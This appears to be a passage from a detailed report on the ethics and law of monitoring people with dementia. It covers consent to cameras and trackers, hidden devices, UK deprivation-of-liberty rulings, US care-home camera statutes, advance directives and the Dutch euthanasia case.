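4. The cameras stayed visible, high in a corner of the bedroom. There were none in the bathrooms, and none recorded sound.
5. A sign on the bedroom door reminded residents, relatives and staff that there was a camera inside.

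Of the 193 people living in the six homes, 66 took part. Some of the other 127 may not have refused, because residents were also left out if their representative said no or never replied.

The best feature of this procedure is that a resident could refuse even if a relative had agreed. She didn't have to give a reason or prove that she understood the camera, and shaking her head was enough. Such a generous rule is easier to follow in a study than in ordinary care, because a resident who stayed out of the study got the care she would have had anyway. If a woman has already spent several nights on the floor, leaving her without a camera may do her much more harm.

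The procedure is weaker at establishing that residents agreed. Bayen and colleagues say that a resident assented by keeping the right to decline, which in effect treats not objecting as agreeing. Some residents probably did agree, but others may not have understood the explanation, or may have forgotten about the camera by the next day, and they would have looked the same to the researchers.

The sign on the door may have helped a little, if the resident could still read it and connect it with the camera. But Lahr and colleagues advise against such signs because anyone in the corridor can see from them that the person inside needs watching. The researchers suggest directly informing the patient, relatives, carers and any visitors whom the sensor might identify. A notice inside the room, where the resident spends more of her time, might be a better reminder.

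### Devices that people can and cannot refuse

Lahr and colleagues point out that people who can take a device off keep some control over when it collects data about them. With a wall or ceiling sensor, they can only refuse consent at the start or stay out of range. These sensors are also easy to forget because they are hard to see.

A person's behaviour can suggest whether they mind being monitored. Suppose that ten of the 20 residents in a care home would mind and ten wouldn't. The home gives all of them wristbands. Eight of the ten who mind take theirs off, and so do two of the others, because the strap itches. Ten residents are still wearing a wristband, and only two of them mind. The staff can't be sure about any one resident, but those who took the wristband off are four times as likely to mind as those who kept it on.

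If the home installs ceiling radar instead, all 20 residents go to bed as usual. Half of them would still mind it, but staff can't tell which half from their behaviour. A manager could truthfully report that nobody has complained about the radar, yet it might be no more popular than a wristband that half the residents pull off.

The type of device is only a rough guide, though. The care home on which Mr Jenkins's case is based first used bands that had to be cut off, and introduced a removable one only after some residents and families asked for it. Some people also avoid fixed devices, as the residents who climb around the mat do. One of the German interviewees said that someone who felt a camera following him would rather go somewhere else, which he could do in a lounge but not in his own bedroom at night.

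Acceptance can also be misleading, because the person may not understand that they are being monitored. When Mr Jenkins first wore the band, he had agreed to wear a watch, not a tracker. The woman who waves at the camera may not know what it is.

The daughter can learn more by giving her mother a way to refuse the camera. She could show her mother the picture on the phone, put a cloth over the lens and ask whether she wants the cloth on or off tonight. If her mother takes it off on most nights, or asks her daughter to, that is evidence that she accepts the camera. If she leaves it on, she may not want the camera, which her daughter could not have learned from months of silence. Managers of care homes could similarly give residents a switch or shutter within reach.

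### Hidden trackers

Some carers go further and disguise the device. Several in Houston had turned AirTags, the small tags Apple sells for finding lost keys and luggage, into watches for relatives with memory loss. According to Katigbak and colleagues, the carers wanted to monitor them inconspicuously, without infringing on their "sense of autonomy and independence". A relative can still take off the watch, but he does not know that he is also refusing to be tracked.

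There are serious arguments for hiding monitoring devices. If a man feels independent on his walks, a disguised tracker preserves that feeling, while a bright plastic band might shame him or start a fight every morning. Visible devices can mark people out as ill, which is partly why Lahr and colleagues prefer unobtrusive sensors. Repeatedly telling someone about a device can also be cruel. If a woman is upset each time she hears about a sensor and has forgotten it an hour later, telling her causes distress without leaving her any better informed.

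But these are mostly arguments for making devices discreet, and a device can be discreet without being secret. Lahr and colleagues recommend an unobtrusive bed sensor for hospital patients with advanced dementia who cannot consent and are likely to fall, because they consider it in the patients' best interests. They still want staff to tell patients about any sensor that records them and to review regularly whether it is needed.

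Secret monitoring is harder to defend. A relative of one of the German patients said that a person who doesn't notice a camera is still being filmed all the time. People behave differently when they know others can see them, and someone who doesn't know can't decide to keep anything private. The man who walks to the lake wouldn't know why his family always seemed to know about his walks. If he found out, he might stop trusting them, and might well object to the next device even if they were open about it.

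Secrecy also makes it too easy for carers to keep monitoring someone. A family that has to persuade a man every morning to wear a tracker has a daily reason to ask whether he needs it. If the tracker is hidden in his watch, the family doesn't have to think about it again until the battery runs out.

The worst case is when carers hide a device because the person has refused it. They are then overruling the person while avoiding the signs that would remind them they are doing so. Emergencies may justify this, for example if a man has twice walked onto a motorway and the only other option is to lock him in. Even then, his family should tell someone outside the household, agree on when they may check his location, and set a date for offering him a visible tracker again. They should probably not use the hidden device if they would be embarrassed to explain the arrangement to his doctor.

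### Tools for talking about monitoring

Researchers have developed several tools to help people discuss monitoring before they reach this point. The most relevant to families is Let's Talk Tech, which guides a person with dementia and a relative or other carer through a conversation about which technologies they would accept. Liougas and colleagues report that it has helped these pairs reach informed compromises, but the 2023 evaluation they cite describes its findings as preliminary.

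*An instrument to facilitate value-driven conversations on surveillance technology* (van Gaans-Riteco, Stoop and colleagues, 2025) describes another tool, a set of ten cards from the Netherlands. Each card describes a basic value, such as security or self-direction, in simple Dutch. People read about a situation involving surveillance technology, choose the three or four cards that matter most to them and explain why. The researchers tried out the cards in 34 interviews on and around dementia wards, with people including nurses, managers and a supplier's employee.

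The researchers used the interviews to improve the cards' wording. One card mentioned using technology to prevent falls, but a nurse objected that technology can't do that, so the researchers changed the text to put more emphasis on detecting risks. Participants said the cards helped them reflect. But the cards were too demanding for residents with moderate to severe dementia, so the researchers asked four residents simpler questions instead. The researchers tested whether people understood the cards and found them useful, but not whether using them changed any decision about a device.

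Howes and colleagues list open questions about locator devices, grouped by the vision for using one, how the decision is made and how it affects those involved. Families, care homes and developers can use the list to structure a discussion if they include everyone concerned and are willing to change the decision later. Seventeen people commented on a draft, including ethicists, health professionals, older adults and relatives. None had dementia, because the researchers expected people with dementia to be hard to recruit and the process relied heavily on written material.

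So these tools suit people who could already take part in an ordinary interview. For people with more severe dementia, continuous consent is more promising: carers keep asking for consent in whatever way the person can still follow. Liougas and colleagues argue for it on ethical grounds and from what went wrong in their own project, but a trial would still have to show that staff can keep it up on a busy ward.

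It doesn't need to take long at home. The man's family could hold out the tracker each morning, tell him in one sentence that it lets them find him if he gets lost, and write down whether he puts it on, pushes it away or takes it off later. After two weeks they could go through the notes with him and with someone who doesn't receive the tracker's data. If he refuses it only on mornings when his son is in a hurry, they could change how they offer it. If he refuses it every day, whoever offers it and however loose the strap is, they should no longer assume that he doesn't understand what he is doing.

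## When monitoring counts as loss of liberty, and who may consent to it

Under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may deprive someone of their liberty only for certain reasons and by a legal procedure, and the person can ask a court to rule quickly on whether the detention is lawful. These rules apply in care homes and private homes as well as prisons, so a family or council that uses sensors to keep someone indoors may need legal authority.

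### The three elements

A deprivation of liberty has three elements, as the barristers Clement and Gannon (2026) explain:

- **Confinement.** Someone keeps the person in a restricted space for a significant period.
- **No valid consent.** The person has not agreed to the confinement.
- **State responsibility.** A public body is responsible, for example because a council arranged the care. Courts have also held the state responsible for some private arrangements that public bodies knew about or should have known about.

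Article 5 protects physical liberty, so even a very intrusive camera doesn't breach it if the camera never leads anyone to stop or steer the person. The camera may still breach Article 8, which protects private life and the home. Monitoring becomes relevant to Article 5 when it helps someone stop a person from leaving.

In England and Wales, a care home or hospital that needs to confine someone who lacks capacity must ask the local council for authorisation under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, and the council sends assessors. The person gets a representative and can challenge the authorisation in the Court of Protection, with free legal representation. A court must authorise confinement anywhere else, including in the person's own home.

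### The acid test of 2014

In *Cheshire West*, a 2014 case about three people who lacked capacity to decide where to live, a majority of the Supreme Court held that a person was confined if they were under "continuous supervision and control" and "not free to leave". This became known as the acid test. It made no difference whether the person was content, how homely the place was or why the restrictions existed. One of the three lived happily with a foster carer and still met the test.

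Lawyers also took the case to mean that people who lacked capacity to decide about their living arrangements could not validly consent to them. If the state was responsible, anyone who lacked this capacity and met the acid test needed the safeguards.

Constant electronic monitoring mattered because supervision could be continuous without anyone in the room. If a resident had a sensor under her mattress and the front door had an alarm, the night staff might not look at her for hours, but they would know if she got up and could stop her if she headed outside. Whether she was free to leave depended on what they would do if she tried, even if she never did.

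Under the test, it also made little legal difference if a care home replaced a lock with a tracker. If staff would fetch a man back whenever he crossed a boundary, he was still supervised and not free to leave.

The year after *Cheshire West*, the Court of Protection considered the case of Mrs L, the 93-year-old whose door sensors would alert her daughter at night. The judge thought the case finely balanced but decided that she was not deprived of her liberty.

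### The ruling of 2 June 2026

Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue a new code of practice under which people who lacked capacity could still consent to their living arrangements through their wishes and feelings. The code contradicted *Cheshire West*, so the Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the Supreme Court whether the minister could lawfully issue it. Seven judges unanimously ruled that the minister could, and overruled *Cheshire West*. The ruling applied throughout the UK immediately.

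The UK Supreme Court's press summary of *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), which lawyers call *AGNI*, lists six errors in the earlier decision, most of them about confinement. The European Court of Human Rights has never used an acid test. It considers the person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how carers impose them. No single factor is decisive, and in difficult cases judges can compare the person's situation with imprisonment in a cell.

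Judges may now consider whether the person objects, how normal the setting is and whether the purpose is to protect them. They must also distinguish limits that other people impose from those that come from the person's own condition, so a care home has not necessarily confined a resident who is too frail to walk out.

The other error was to treat a lack of legal capacity as a lack of valid consent. A person can validly consent if they have a basic awareness of their living arrangements and can communicate whether they are "happy or unhappy" with them. They don't need to be able to weigh up the alternatives, as they would to have capacity under the Mental Capacity Act. A woman who can't explain why she needs a care home, or what would happen if she left, might still consent to living there by showing that she likes it.

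This consent can take someone's living arrangements outside Article 5, but it doesn't authorise everything that carers do to them. For example, being happy in her care home doesn't mean a resident has agreed to a camera over her bed.

The judges also set limits on the new approach. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) quotes them as saying that nobody should infer valid consent where there is "serious doubt". They recognised that people who are unhappy with restrictive care may not object to it. They listed "electronic and other monitoring" with sedatives and physical restraints as measures that carers could overuse, misuse or abuse. They also accepted that someone can be deprived of liberty in their own home.

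### What staff should look for

On 15 June, the Department of Health and Social Care published interim guidance for England and Wales, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026). It tells staff to consider the restrictions first and then whether the person consents to them. Signs of objection include trying to leave and pushing carers away. Staff should also watch for sedation, fear of the consequences and a wish not to be a burden, any of which could stop someone from objecting.

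According to the guidance, compliance is not automatically consent, and staff should consider how they know what the person "actually understands and wants". Finding out may take several visits, conversations with family and a review of the person's notes. Staff should also consider earlier wishes or behaviour that might indicate an objection. If they can't tell whether someone objects, or the person seems content only on some days, they should refer the case to the council or the Court of Protection.

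Northern Ireland's health department issued its own interim guidance on 23 June. The government in London has promised more, including case studies.

Judges have meanwhile been working out what the ruling means in practice. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post- AGNI case tracker* (2026) notes that most of their decisions depend on the facts of each case and do not bind other courts. But the decisions suggest that objections matter a great deal.

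*Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) describes an October hearing in which a council argued that BW, a young autistic woman, was not deprived of her liberty. She had her own flat and key, could keep staff out except in an emergency, and could go out alone under an agreement about where she went and how she kept in touch. The judge disagreed, saying that BW was objecting "as loudly and frequently as her condition enables her to do". In another case that month, the court treated a person's objections to an early evening curfew as "compelling" evidence of a deprivation of liberty.

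A judge found that twin sisters who lived together under restrictions were not deprived of their liberty. They seemed at home, saw their family and did not appear to object. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) explains that the sisters still had protection under other laws, including regular reviews of their care and, where necessary, an independent advocate.

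### The case for the ruling

The ruling gives people with dementia more say over whether the law regards them as detained. Under the acid test, a man who loved his care home could have the same legal status as one who rattled its front door every afternoon. The test treated the contented man's feelings as irrelevant because he could not pass a capacity test, though this made some sense as a precaution. Jaworska and Shiffrin, who defend the authority of the present self, would have reason to welcome the change.

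It should also reduce the number of assessments, and the government expects the number of authorisations to drop significantly. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* (2026) describes the increase in applications caused by *Cheshire West* as dramatic. Official figures for England show a rise from fewer than 14,000 a year before the decision to more than 330,000 in 2023–24. Fewer assessments of settled residents would give assessors more time for people who want to go home.

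Under the new approach, judges can also consider whether monitoring has replaced a tighter restriction. For example, residents gain freedom if a care home unlocks its garden and relies on a door sensor instead.

### The case against it

Three charities that intervened in the case, the National Autistic Society, Mencap and Mind, reacted furiously to the result, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Government issues interim guidance on Supreme Court judgment on deprivations of liberty* (2026). Wells, a constitutional critic, argues in *The Discipline of Reasons* (2026) that the court arguably allowed a violation of Magna Carta's guarantee that nobody may be detained except by the law of the land.

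The most serious practical worry is that staff will mistake compliance for contentment. The assessments partly served to find out whether a quiet resident was happy, but a care home may now decide that she is and conclude that she doesn't need one. The people making that judgment may also have imposed the restrictions, and they have less work if they find that she consents.

Even experienced assessors can misjudge whether someone is deprived of their liberty. A council's senior assessor concluded that a care home resident known as TW was not, but the assessor had been unable to engage with TW. TW had repeatedly objected to living there, though she expressed this mostly to people from outside the home. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) reports that at the hearing the council no longer defended the assessor's conclusion and took a neutral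 position.

Monitoring can make staff more likely to miss a resident's objection to being confined. A man who finds the front door locked may bang on it, which makes it obvious that he wants to leave. If a chair sensor alerts staff when he gets up, a carer can meet him in the corridor and offer him tea before he reaches the door. This may well be kinder, but if it happens every afternoon, he never gets far enough to try the handle, and staff record that he is settled. He is no freer to leave, yet there is less evidence that he objects. A care home that relies on its residents' contentment should therefore record how often staff turn them back as well as how often they complain.

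Some people may lose the safeguards even if no one has found that they consent. In a September case about AR, a 25-year-old man with a learning disability and autism, the judge decided that AR was not confined, partly because he would need close supervision wherever he lived. Mental Health Law Online's *Re AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)* (2026) notes that the judge thought AR could not have given valid consent if he had been confined. The reasoning about supervision could also exclude many people with advanced dementia from the safeguards. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) reports the judge's warning that highly restrictive care might fall outside Article 5 because it takes place somewhere homely.

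The safeguards also had practical value. Rightful Lives' *DoLS in the Court of Protection* describes Anne, an older woman with dementia who went into hospital after a fall. She wanted to go home, but a social worker planned to send her to a care home. Because Anne had a deprivation of liberty authorisation, she got free legal representation to challenge it. Her son agreed to release money from her house to pay for carers, and she returned home, where she later died. Anne couldn't physically leave the hospital and needed round-the-clock care, so it is unclear whether she would qualify for the same help today.

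Other laws still protect people in Anne's position but don't give them the same automatic route to a court. On balance, the court was right to let people's feelings count, but it made the safeguards depend on a judgment that busy staff often can't make reliably. The "serious doubt" limit will protect people only if staff are willing to admit their doubts.

39 Essex Chambers point out that the critics cannot take this ruling to the European Court of Human Rights, because it did not decide any particular person's rights. If a British court later finds that someone is not deprived of their liberty, that person could presumably bring their own case there.

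### The reform that has not arrived

In 2019, Parliament passed the Liberty Protection Safeguards to replace the existing safeguards. They would cover people's own homes as well as care homes and hospitals, so fewer cases would need to go to court. The government postponed them in 2023, then said in October 2025 that it would consult on them in the first half of 2026. The older safeguards were still in use in autumn 2026, and judges were applying the new definition of deprivation of liberty to them.

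### Who may authorise a camera

The English rules on liberty don't determine who may agree to a camera. If a resident lacks capacity, whoever decides must follow the Mental Capacity Act's best-interests checklist. Several US states have laws specifically about cameras in care-home rooms. These laws mainly give residents and their families a right to install a camera, often out of fear of abuse or neglect, and specify whose consent is needed.

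Texas, Illinois and Minnesota show how much these laws differ:

| | Texas | Illinois | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may consent for a resident who can't | A guardian if a court has declared the resident incapable, otherwise a legal representative | A guardian with full powers; otherwise a healthcare agent or certain relatives, after a doctor's finding | A guardian, a healthcare agent or someone the resident named in writing, after a medical professional's finding |
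| Whether someone must ask the resident first | Not required | Required, unless a guardian with full powers consents | Required |
| Whether the resident's objection prevents the camera | No such rule | Yes, except against a guardian with full powers | Yes |
| Whether a roommate must consent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Minnesota gives residents the strongest protection. Before consenting to a monitoring device on a resident's behalf, a representative must explain to her what kind of device it is, who might see the recordings and that she can refuse. She can refuse in speech, by a visible sign or with a communication aid, even if she doesn't understand the device well enough to consent to it. Even a court-appointed guardian can't override her refusal under this law.

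Illinois has nearly the same rule for relatives and healthcare agents, and requires them to ask the resident in front of a staff member. This is a useful precaution, because a daughter who wants a camera might otherwise take a vague answer as a yes. But a guardian with full powers can consent without asking, so the residents with the least legal authority have no right to object.

Neither state requires the resident to show that she accepts the camera. If she looks blankly at the person who asks, the representative can go ahead. SafelyYou's consent procedure has the same weakness, which affects the people whose dementia is most severe.

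Roommates have a separate veto, since a camera aimed at one bed may also record the person in the next. They can also consent with conditions. In Texas, for example, a roommate can insist that the camera point away from them and that nobody record sound. If a roommate in Illinois or Minnesota refuses, the home must try to accommodate the resident who wants the camera, for instance by offering her a place in another shared room. If she chooses a private room instead, she must pay for it.

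### Applying the rules to the camera and the tracker

In England, the camera on the woman's wardrobe would not by itself deprive her of her liberty. That could change if her daughter used it to keep her in, for example by locking the front door and telling her through a speaker to go back to bed whenever she got up. Even then, a judge would give weight to the fact that she is in her own home and seems content, and it would count as a deprivation of liberty only if the state were responsible in some way.

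Her waving would not prove valid consent to being kept in. She might like the camera and still want to go out, or not understand that it has anything to do with the locked door. Her written refusal doesn't settle whether she consents to being kept in either, because it was about being watched, not about staying indoors. The refusal matters more to her right to privacy and to the best-interests decision about the camera.

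Suppose she moved into an American care home and her daughter wanted to put the camera there. In Minnesota, the daughter would have to explain it and ask her. If she shook her head, the camera wouldn't be allowed. If she smiled, her daughter could probably consent for her, provided the daughter was her legal representative and a medical professional had found that her mother couldn't understand the decision. The woman's lawyer might argue that her old statement already counts as an objection, but the law seems to concern what a resident says or does when asked. In Texas, her present reaction wouldn't have this legal effect.

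The man in the tracker case is not confined while he walks where he likes and comes home by himself. If his family force the strap onto his wrist, they may be treating him badly, but this is restraint rather than confinement. The Mental Capacity Act allows restraint only if it is proportionate to the danger and they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to him.

His position would be different in a care home that set the tracker's boundary at the garden gate and sent staff to bring him back. If he argued or struggled each time, he would be objecting to confinement, and the home should seek authorisation. If he only took the tracker off, staff couldn't tell whether he disliked the strap or wanted to get past the gate. The guidance says they should refer this sort of doubt to the council.

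His earlier agreement to the tracker would not count as valid consent, because valid consent depends on how he experiences his situation now. He had also agreed to it so that he could keep walking, not so that staff could stop him at the gate.

The American camera laws would not help him, because they cover cameras and sound recorders in residents' rooms, not GPS trackers. In Minnesota, a resident can shake her head to stop her guardian from installing a camera in her room, but the same law gives the man no right to refuse a tracker on his wrist.

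## Deciding about monitoring in advance

The woman in the camera case and the man in the tracker case both tried to settle the question of monitoring early, but neither succeeded. This is partly because the law gives much more force to advance decisions about medical treatment than to those about monitoring, and partly because people's wishes and the devices change over time.

### What a directive can bind

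In England and Wales, an advance decision binds others only if it refuses medical treatment, so the woman's statement and the man's agreement are just evidence of what they wanted. A valid refusal of treatment that fits the situation has the same effect as one made when the treatment is offered. Ruck Keene (2026) points out in *Advance Decisions* that it may bind doctors even if the patient by then seems to want the treatment.

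Nobody can insist on a treatment in advance, but Ruck Keene adds that a request for one still counts as a past wish when others decide in the person's best interests, and that a written request carries more weight. The same should apply to a request for a tracker.

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, even an advance refusal of treatment stops being valid if the person withdraws it while they have capacity, later gives an attorney power over the same decision, or does anything else "clearly inconsistent" with it.

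In *Re PW (Jehovah's Witness)*, Mr Justice Poole (2021) had to apply this rule to a real case like that of Dworkin's imagined Witness. In 2001, Mrs W had signed a witnessed document refusing blood "under any and all circumstances". Twenty years later she was in hospital with Alzheimer's and severe anaemia from a bleeding stomach tumour. A geriatrician asked if she would accept blood to save her life, and she said she would, "if it was clean blood". Half an hour later she refused, and answered "In that case, I'll die" when he told her she would die.

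Poole decided that she lacked capacity and that her old refusal of blood was no longer valid. Law & Religion UK's *Jehovah's Witnesses, blood transfusions and capacity* (2021) explains that he found she had acted in a way clearly inconsistent with the refusal, and that a transfusion was in her best interests. A statement about cameras is hardly more likely to be upheld than such an explicit refusal.

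American law also concentrates on medical care, and even there institutions won't accept some directives. Kollisch, Santulli and Bernat (2021) report in *The Limits of Advance Directives in Maintaining Autonomy* that lawyers for nursing homes routinely advise staff not to follow instructions that forbid feeding by mouth. Minnesota lets residents name in writing who may consent to cameras for them, so they can choose the decision-maker in advance even if they can't make the decision binding.

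### Let's Talk Tech

Clara Berridge, a social work researcher at the University of Washington, and her colleagues designed the conversation guide Let's Talk Tech for people whose dementia is still mild. The person and their main carer use it together on a computer or tablet, without a professional.

*Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2022) describes a planning tool with four modules, which cover location tracking outside the home, activity sensors inside it, web cameras and talking companion robots. Each module explains what the technology does and describes its main benefits and risks, then asks the person with dementia and their care partner to discuss it. The person with dementia records whether they would want the technology, and on what conditions, or whether they would prefer an alternative. At the end, the pair get a summary they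 can change later.

The researchers invited 110 people with mild Alzheimer's to a pilot. Of these, 33 enrolled with a carer, and 29 pairs finished, completing all four modules. Nearly all of these pairs were white married couples or partners. About half found the conversation uncomfortable, but all of those who did said it was worth it.

Berridge (2024), in *Technologies for Caregiving and Aging in Place*, reports what the 29 people with dementia wanted:

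| Preference | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know if a technology is monitoring them (one gave no answer) | 27 | 0 | 1 |
| To stop using a technology that makes them uncomfortable | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| To pause a technology when they want privacy | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| To be asked again in case their feelings change | 21 | 3 | 5 |

Berridge also lists the individual choices of 16 people. If her numbering follows the order of the modules, 11 would accept location tracking and only one refused it, while three would accept a web camera, six refused it and seven were unsure. With so many people undecided about cameras, many directives would have to record that the person was unsure.

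*Preliminary Efficacy of Let's Talk Tech* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2023) compared the pairs before and after they used the tool. Carers felt better prepared to make decisions, and their accuracy about the other person's preferences rose by 30.5%. The study had no control group, and carers took the second survey an average of four days after sitting beside the person as he or she recorded those preferences. Their accuracy may therefore have improved mainly because they remembered the answers. That is still useful, since several of the people with dementia could not remember the tool well enough to rate it.

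A larger trial, with a planned enrolment of 240, began in February 2025, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *The "Let's Talk Tech" Tool to Support Decision Making About Technology Use*. According to the entries on Veeva and TrialX, researchers randomly assign pairs to use the tool or do nothing, with the final survey three months after the first. The trial was still recruiting in mid-2026 and does not seem to have published results. It should show whether the tool improves understanding, but three months is too short to find out whether people still want the same things once their dementia is severe, or whether their families do what they asked.

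### Whether advance wishes hold

Most research on how long stated wishes last concerns medical care near the end of life. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional interview.

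These figures probably exaggerate how often people really change their minds, because the review counted anyone whose answer changed even once. If nobody's real preference ever changed but one yes-or-no answer in ten was a mistake, about 18% of people would appear to change their minds over two interviews, and 41% over five. But mistakes can't explain every change, since in some studies changes were associated with events such as a recent stay in hospital.

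Broad values may last longer than specific choices, but the evidence is mixed. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Only 61% gave stable answers about how important it was to extend their lives, compared with 86% for staying independent and 86% for being comfortable. Murali and colleagues found that patients' overall goals changed about as often as their preferences for particular treatments. The reasons for a choice may therefore last no longer than the choice itself, but they are still worth writing down because they help others interpret it.

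People are also poor at foreseeing life with an illness. They tend to assume they will want later what they want now, which psychologists call projection bias. Kollisch and colleagues note that older people are often content with a quality of life they once thought intolerable. Monitoring is hard to imagine too, and dementia makes this harder by impairing abstract thinking. In the Let's Talk Tech pilot, some people struggled to say what they wanted because they didn't think they needed any of the devices yet. Participants from 12 of the 29 pairs asked for more scenarios about the future, but Berridge and colleagues warn that people imagine such scenarios inaccurately.

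This leaves a narrow period for planning. Someone who plans before a diagnosis is mostly guessing. Two carers in the pilot, however, thought their partners had already reached the middle stages, when answering questions took a lot of help. One believed her partner would have made better decisions earlier on and worried less about a camera judging him.

There seems to be no good measure of how often directives fit the decision that eventually arises, and no study that has followed people's views on cameras or trackers from before dementia into its later stages.

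### When the device has changed

Advance decisions about monitoring can become outdated as the technology changes. A woman who refused a camera in 2020 may have pictured her son watching her on his phone, but in 2030 he might offer a sensor that produces no images and calls for help only if she falls. Similarly, a man who agreed to a tracker that showed his position might not have agreed to one that also estimates his mood and reports it to an insurer.

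Families could borrow a sensible test that English law uses for medical refusals. A refusal does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances have arisen which the person didn't anticipate and which would have affected the decision. This resembles Bae's suggestion of checking whether what the person feared has happened. Under this test, the woman's son would have to explain why the new sensor avoids what she disliked about the camera. If she objected to anyone knowing when she gets up at night, the sensor wouldn't avoid it.

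It therefore helps to describe a device by what it detects, who finds out, what it stores and what people may do with the information. Let's Talk Tech avoids naming products so as not to promote them, which should also help the answers stay relevant for longer. But many of the pairs wanted photographs and links, and it is hard to decide about a device when the description is too general to picture. In an instruction, a person could name a current device as an example and then say what makes it acceptable.

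### "Track me even if I object"

The man's agreement didn't cover what should happen if he resisted. He could have added a self-binding clause, an instruction to follow his earlier decision despite later objections. Psychiatrists call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. People with bipolar disorder use such contracts to authorise treatment during manic episodes, when they would often refuse it. Kollisch and colleagues say that the status of these contracts in dementia is untested. On one American form, the Dartmouth Dementia Directive, people can already choose whether carers should follow the directive despite what the person says later, or just consider it and decide by current circumstances.

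There is a good case for enforcing such a clause about a tracker. The man may know that he will forget why he needs it, and he may care more about his walks than about a few bad minutes each morning. His family would also know that he had considered that he might resist, so they wouldn't have to guess whether his agreement covered it.

But the comparison with bipolar disorder is weaker than it looks. Someone who has been manic before knows what they are binding themselves against, and when they recover, they can thank their doctors, complain or cancel the contract. The man has never had dementia and, like Margo, will not recover to say whether he approves. A manic episode also ends, whereas his family might have to overpower him every day for years. Relatives who want him tracked also have an interest in encouraging him to sign.

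Most people may not want to bind themselves this way. In the Let's Talk Tech pilot, 26 of 29 participants wanted to be able to stop using a technology that made them uncomfortable. The question didn't cover later stages, when they might not understand the device, so some might still have signed a clause limited to that situation.

A self-binding clause should count as a strong reason to keep trying to get him to wear the tracker. His family could offer it at different times, change the strap and accept some grumbling. But the clause alone should not justify holding him down, and under English law it could not, because restraint must be proportionate to the danger, whatever he signed.

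A clause that forbids a camera "even if I seem happy with it" is easier to honour, since nobody has to use force to follow it. But if the woman falls, she could lie on the floor all night for the sake of a concern she no longer has. If she wants others to accept that risk, she should say so explicitly.

### The Dutch euthanasia case

The Dutch euthanasia case of 2016 that Wijsbek and Nys discuss is an extreme example of weighing a written request against present behaviour. Buijsen writes in *Mutatis Mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* that the 74-year-old patient had seen her mother spend years in a nursing home with dementia. Soon after her own diagnosis, she asked in writing for euthanasia once she could no longer live at home but while she was "still somewhat competent". In 2015 she changed the timing to "when I consider the time right".

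She later said at home that she wanted to die, but "not now". After she moved into a nursing home, she told the geriatrician much the same thing. Her husband asked the geriatrician to act on the document. The geriatrician secretly put a sedative in the woman's coffee. The woman woke during the lethal injection and tried to sit up, and her family helped hold her down while the geriatrician finished.

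A review committee found that the doctor had broken the rules, because the request was unclear and she should have stopped when the patient resisted. A disciplinary board reprimanded her, and a higher board reduced the reprimand to a warning. In April 2020, the Supreme Court upheld her acquittal and overturned the warning.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) held that a doctor may act on a written request for euthanasia from a patient who can no longer express their will because of advanced dementia. The request must specifically cover that situation, but the doctor can interpret it in light of other evidence of what the patient intended. The patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The doctor may not act if the patient's words or behaviour show that their condition isn't the one they described. According to Buijsen, what a patient says after losing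 the ability to form a will on the matter does not automatically cancel the request.

Buijsen thinks the judgment is flawed because the court never considered the patient's fundamental rights. He also regrets that nobody established why she had added that she would choose the time herself. Her wording made the instruction depend on a judgment she would lose the ability to make, which anyone writing an instruction should avoid.

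Doctors rarely rely on advance requests for euthanasia. They did so in 14 of the 947 Dutch euthanasia cases involving dementia from 2012 to 2019. Schadenberg (2026), who runs a campaign against euthanasia, gives similar figures for 2025 in *Netherlands 2025 euthanasia report*, where 11 of 499 patients were no longer competent.

The ruling applies only partly to monitoring. It concerns a request, so it is more relevant to the man's tracker than to the woman's refusal of a camera. It also permits doctors to act but does not require them to, under a law written for euthanasia. The patient's unbearable suffering gave the doctor a reason to act apart from the document, whereas the man is only annoyed by a strap. In euthanasia cases, two independent doctors must advise beforehand and a committee reviews every reported death, but usually nobody checks on a family using a tracking app.

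Monitoring is also reversible. The man's family can correct a mistake the next day, so they need less certainty than a doctor does before they try the tracker. But they also have less excuse for ignoring his objections, because they can stop, watch how he reacts and try something else.

The Dutch court let a written request stand despite what the patient said later, while the English court set aside Mrs W's written refusal. In both cases, the family got the result it wanted. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but people who expect to disagree with their family should name someone outside the family to speak for them.

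### A sample instruction

A person with early dementia who likes walking alone might write:

> I walk by the river most mornings and want to keep doing it alone for as long as I can. If I start getting lost, I would rather carry a tracker than stay indoors. My daughter Ruth may look up where I am only if I am more than an hour late. Nobody else may see my location unless I am missing, and nobody may keep a record of my walks. I do not want a camera in my bedroom or bathroom, because I don't want anyone to see me undressed. A sensor that makes no pictures and only calls for help is fine. If someone offers me a new kind of device, judge it by what it lets people see and know. If I take the tracker off, find out what is bothering me. Try another kind, and tell me each time what it is for. If I still refuse after two weeks, stop. Do not force it on me. Hide it only if I have been in serious danger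 on a walk and you would otherwise have to lock me in. My friend Tom, who does not get the data, must agree first, and you must all reconsider after a month. If I seem happy with something I have refused here, show me what it does. If I still like it, you may use it. Ask me about all this every six months, and write down what I say.

In England, Ruth would have to consider all this, but it would not bind her. Someone else might reasonably ask his family, for example, to persist for longer than two weeks or to keep cameras out however content he seems.

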